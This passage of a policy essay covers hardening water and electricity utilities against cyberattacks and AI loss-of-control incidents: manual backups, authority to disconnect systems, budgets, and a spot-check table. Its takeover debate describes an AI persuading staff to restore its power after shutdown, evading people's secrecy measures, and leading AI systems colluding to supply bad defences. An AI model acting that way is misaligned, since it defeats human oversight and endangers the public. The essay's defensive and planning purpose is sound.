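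Water is less strictly regulated. Federal law requires utilities that serve more than 3,300 people to review their emergency response plans every five years, but it doesn't expressly require them to practise running the system by hand. A regulator could close this gap by requiring a yearly drill. A one-day drill for ten people working eight-hour shifts would take only about 80 hours of work, though a small town might still need help to pay for it.

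### The programme to study analogue backups

After the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, a group of US senators introduced versions of a bill in 2016, 2017 and 2019 to set up a programme to study simpler ways of protecting energy systems. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' report on the 2019 version, *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019), points out that Ukraine relied more on manual technology than most American utilities did.

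Congress included the programme in a defence law in December 2019. The text, reproduced by CustomsMobile, required the Department of Energy to run a two-year pilot with companies that volunteered. The department had to evaluate ways to isolate and defend the most critical systems, including "analog and nondigital control systems" and physical controls. The law authorised $10 million for the pilot and $1.5 million for a working group and reports, but gave no agency the power to issue new rules.

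Most of the task force's published results do not address how to keep physical control usable. Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force (SEI-ETF)* lists a searchable guide to more than 75 security standards, a model layout for electricity companies' control networks, 20 categories of vulnerability, and a national Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE) strategy published in June 2022. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER's Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force*, an international standards body and a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses have adopted parts of this work.

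None of the listed publications is a study of how well analogue or manual backups work. Such a study may exist, because the law required a report to Congress on the feasibility of each method studied and kept the information that companies shared confidential. But the published list is little help to a utility deciding whether to scrap its old manual panel.

CIE is the programme's most useful public legacy, but its funding is uncertain. The Department of Energy (2025) requested $150 million in 2026 funding for the office that sponsors CIE, down from $200 million. Most of the requested money is for other work.

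### Deciding who may disconnect what

Operators in an emergency shouldn't have to work out who is allowed to unplug something. A simple rule is to give each decision to the most junior person whose employer could tolerate the consequences of a false alarm. A shift operator at a water utility could cut remote access without asking anyone, since a mistake would only mean some extra driving for staff. A plant manager could disconnect an AI system that schedules the pumps. Cutting off a town's electricity should need approval from someone much more senior.

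Gruetzemacher proposes a similar system for governments, in which more damaging measures require higher authority. He suggests using a measure once the incident threatens about as much harm as the measure would cause. This makes sense, but officials would have to estimate both harms quickly and with poor information.

The US president can already declare a grid security emergency, which lets the energy secretary issue orders to protect or restore the grid. But someone has to recognise the emergency first, and RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* warns that governments have no common framework for analysing or responding to a loss of control.

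Gruetzemacher also raises the possibility that staff should shut down infrastructure by default when they can't reach anyone in charge. This rule would be dangerous for a power grid, because an attacker could cause a blackout by cutting the phone lines. It makes more sense for computers running an AI system under suspicion, where a mistaken shutdown does less harm.

One proposal for the grid is a physical shutdown control that no cyberattack can bypass, with two people needed to restart the system. Requiring a second person makes it harder for an AI to talk someone into restoring its power too soon. But it would also lengthen an accidental blackout, and it adds little protection if both people act on the same forged message.

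### Where to spend a limited budget

Running everything by hand is usually too expensive. At $100,000 a year per employee, staffing 50 substations around the clock would take 210 people and cost $21 million a year. Staffing only the ten that supply hospitals, waterworks and the power stations needed to restart the grid would take 42 people and cost $4.2 million, but the other 40 substations would have to wait for a travelling crew. This is a reasonable compromise if engineers can supply those essential sites separately from other customers, which they should test before relying on it.

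Disconnecting a site from the network protects it from most remote attacks but makes it slower to repair. If remote access lets engineers fix 100 faults a year without a three-hour round trip, disconnection would add 300 hours of driving a year, and customers would wait longer for each repair. Disconnected sites can also still be attacked. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site, reached computers that had no internet connection, probably on a USB stick.

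Many sites would do better with hardware that sends readings out but physically can't carry commands in. Operators in the control room can still see a fault, but someone has to go to the site to fix it. Where that takes too long, the utility could install a key switch that enables remote access only while someone at the site allows it.

The choice between staff and automation depends on the kind of automation. At the same wages, one round-the-clock post costs $420,000 a year, enough to fit timer relays at 420 stations. A utility should install simple protective devices first, then pay people to handle the problems those devices can't. Replacing the people with networked software is much riskier because it removes a check and gives an attacker another way in.

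### Would hardening stop a capable AI?

Researchers disagree about whether measures like these, known as hardening, could help prevent an AI takeover. Gruetzemacher thinks they could, because people don't have to outwit an AI if they can rely on physical and mathematical limits that it can't get around. For example, robots could stop working unless equipment under human control regularly renewed their authorisation. He also wants governments to prepare food, medicine and power supplies for a long shutdown. Leaders would be more willing to order a shutdown if they knew people would get through it, and an AI that understood this might be less likely to attempt a takeover.

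In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater of RAND accept that no defence against a superintelligent AI would be perfect, but argue that each layer can use up the AI's time and resources and make people more likely to detect it. In their example, two people try to keep a message secret from an AI. They move their encryption key offline, shield their equipment so that it leaks no radio signals, and then switch to a random key, which makes the encryption unbreakable with any amount of computing power. The AI might then try to persuade somebody to reveal the message, but it is less likely to succeed if several people have to agree.

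Critics answer that human attackers have already beaten many such safeguards, and that the world has too many weak points to protect. If 1,000 sites each have a 99.9 per cent chance of withstanding an attack, the chance that at least one fails is about 63 per cent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). One failed pumping station is a local problem, whereas one stolen pathogen could kill people around the world. So the critics' argument is much stronger for biological and nuclear weapons than for water and electricity, where an attacker would have to defeat many sites at once.

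Another objection is that people would need AI to build the best defences. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, disputes a scenario in which companies create superhuman AI by 2027 and, in one ending, it wipes out humanity by 2030. He thinks people could defend themselves against an AI's use of biotechnology, hacking and persuasion better than the scenario assumes. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, points out that the defences would come from AI systems. If the best systems were working together against people, they could fail to produce the defences or produce bad ones.

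This is a serious problem for complicated defences such as AI that searches for intruders. It hardly affects a timer relay, which an electrician can buy, understand and test without help from AI. Utilities should therefore install the simple protections while people can still check them, even if nobody can agree on the complicated ones.

The speed of AI progress is harder to deal with, because utilities keep pumps and transformers for decades and replacing their controls across a country would take many years. If AI became superhuman within a few years, most of that work might still be unfinished. Hardening would also do little against a weapon or technology that nobody had foreseen.

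Krueger (2026), in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, argues that other kinds of resilience are pointless if humanity goes extinct. That is a good reason to put prevention first, but water companies should still protect their pumps, since the electricians who fit the relays wouldn't otherwise be researching AI safety. Protecting infrastructure does compete with prevention for politicians' attention. It could also do more harm than good, because a government that felt protected might permit more dangerous AI.

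Preventing superintelligence from being built would require enough governments to agree to stop development and let others verify that they had. Supporters of one proposed treaty admit that the political will for it doesn't yet exist. A utility can install relays and train its staff without a treaty. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes incident response and resilience as necessary, particularly where prevention is difficult. It also suggests that countries and companies share reports of AI incidents, much as competing aircraft makers pool accident data.

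People who doubt that AI will attempt a takeover may find an economic argument more convincing. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects AI accidents to become common and argues that countries able to absorb them cheaply will gain an advantage. In a hypothetical example, a country that earns $100 billion a year from AI but loses $60 billion to accidents does worse than a more careful country that earns $80 billion and loses $20 billion. This argument gives governments a reason to pay for hardening, whatever they think of the risk of extinction.

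Hardening is best supported as a defense against ordinary attackers and against an AI that still needs to break into many separate systems. There is little evidence on whether it would work against anything more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts to build resilience to AI "uneven and largely untested".

### A test for one utility

With a utility's permission, a local councillor, insurer or journalist could test it in about a day. The tester should choose the site and shift, because the utility might have prepared one station especially well. The utility wouldn't have to publish its suppliers' names, which Lampe and Wright advise keeping out of public records.

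| What the visitor does | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Asks which functions must survive and how long each can stop | Managers show a written list with times | There is no list, or everything is on it |
| Picks a pump and asks what stops software from wrecking it | Staff point to a device that software can't override | They mention only passwords, firewalls or other software |
| Asks the people on shift to run it with its computer controls off | They start and stop it safely without outside help | They need the vendor, or the hand switch doesn't work |
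| Phones the emergency crew without warning | Enough people can arrive before stored supplies run out | Too few answer, or they have promised to help elsewhere first |
| Asks to see a spare for the part that takes longest to replace | It is on site, or a written agreement reserves one | The utility would have to order it |
| Asks the shift operator to disconnect remote access | The operator does it without asking anyone | The operator needs permission or doesn't know how |
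| Asks for the report on the last manual drill | It is less than a year old, lists problems and shows who fixed them | There is no report, or the same problems appear every year |

Staff should do the pump and disconnection tests at a quiet time, with an engineer present. A utility that fails either test fails overall, however good its paperwork is. If it passes both but fails something else, the visitor should agree a date for fixing the problem and return without saying beforehand which pump they will test.
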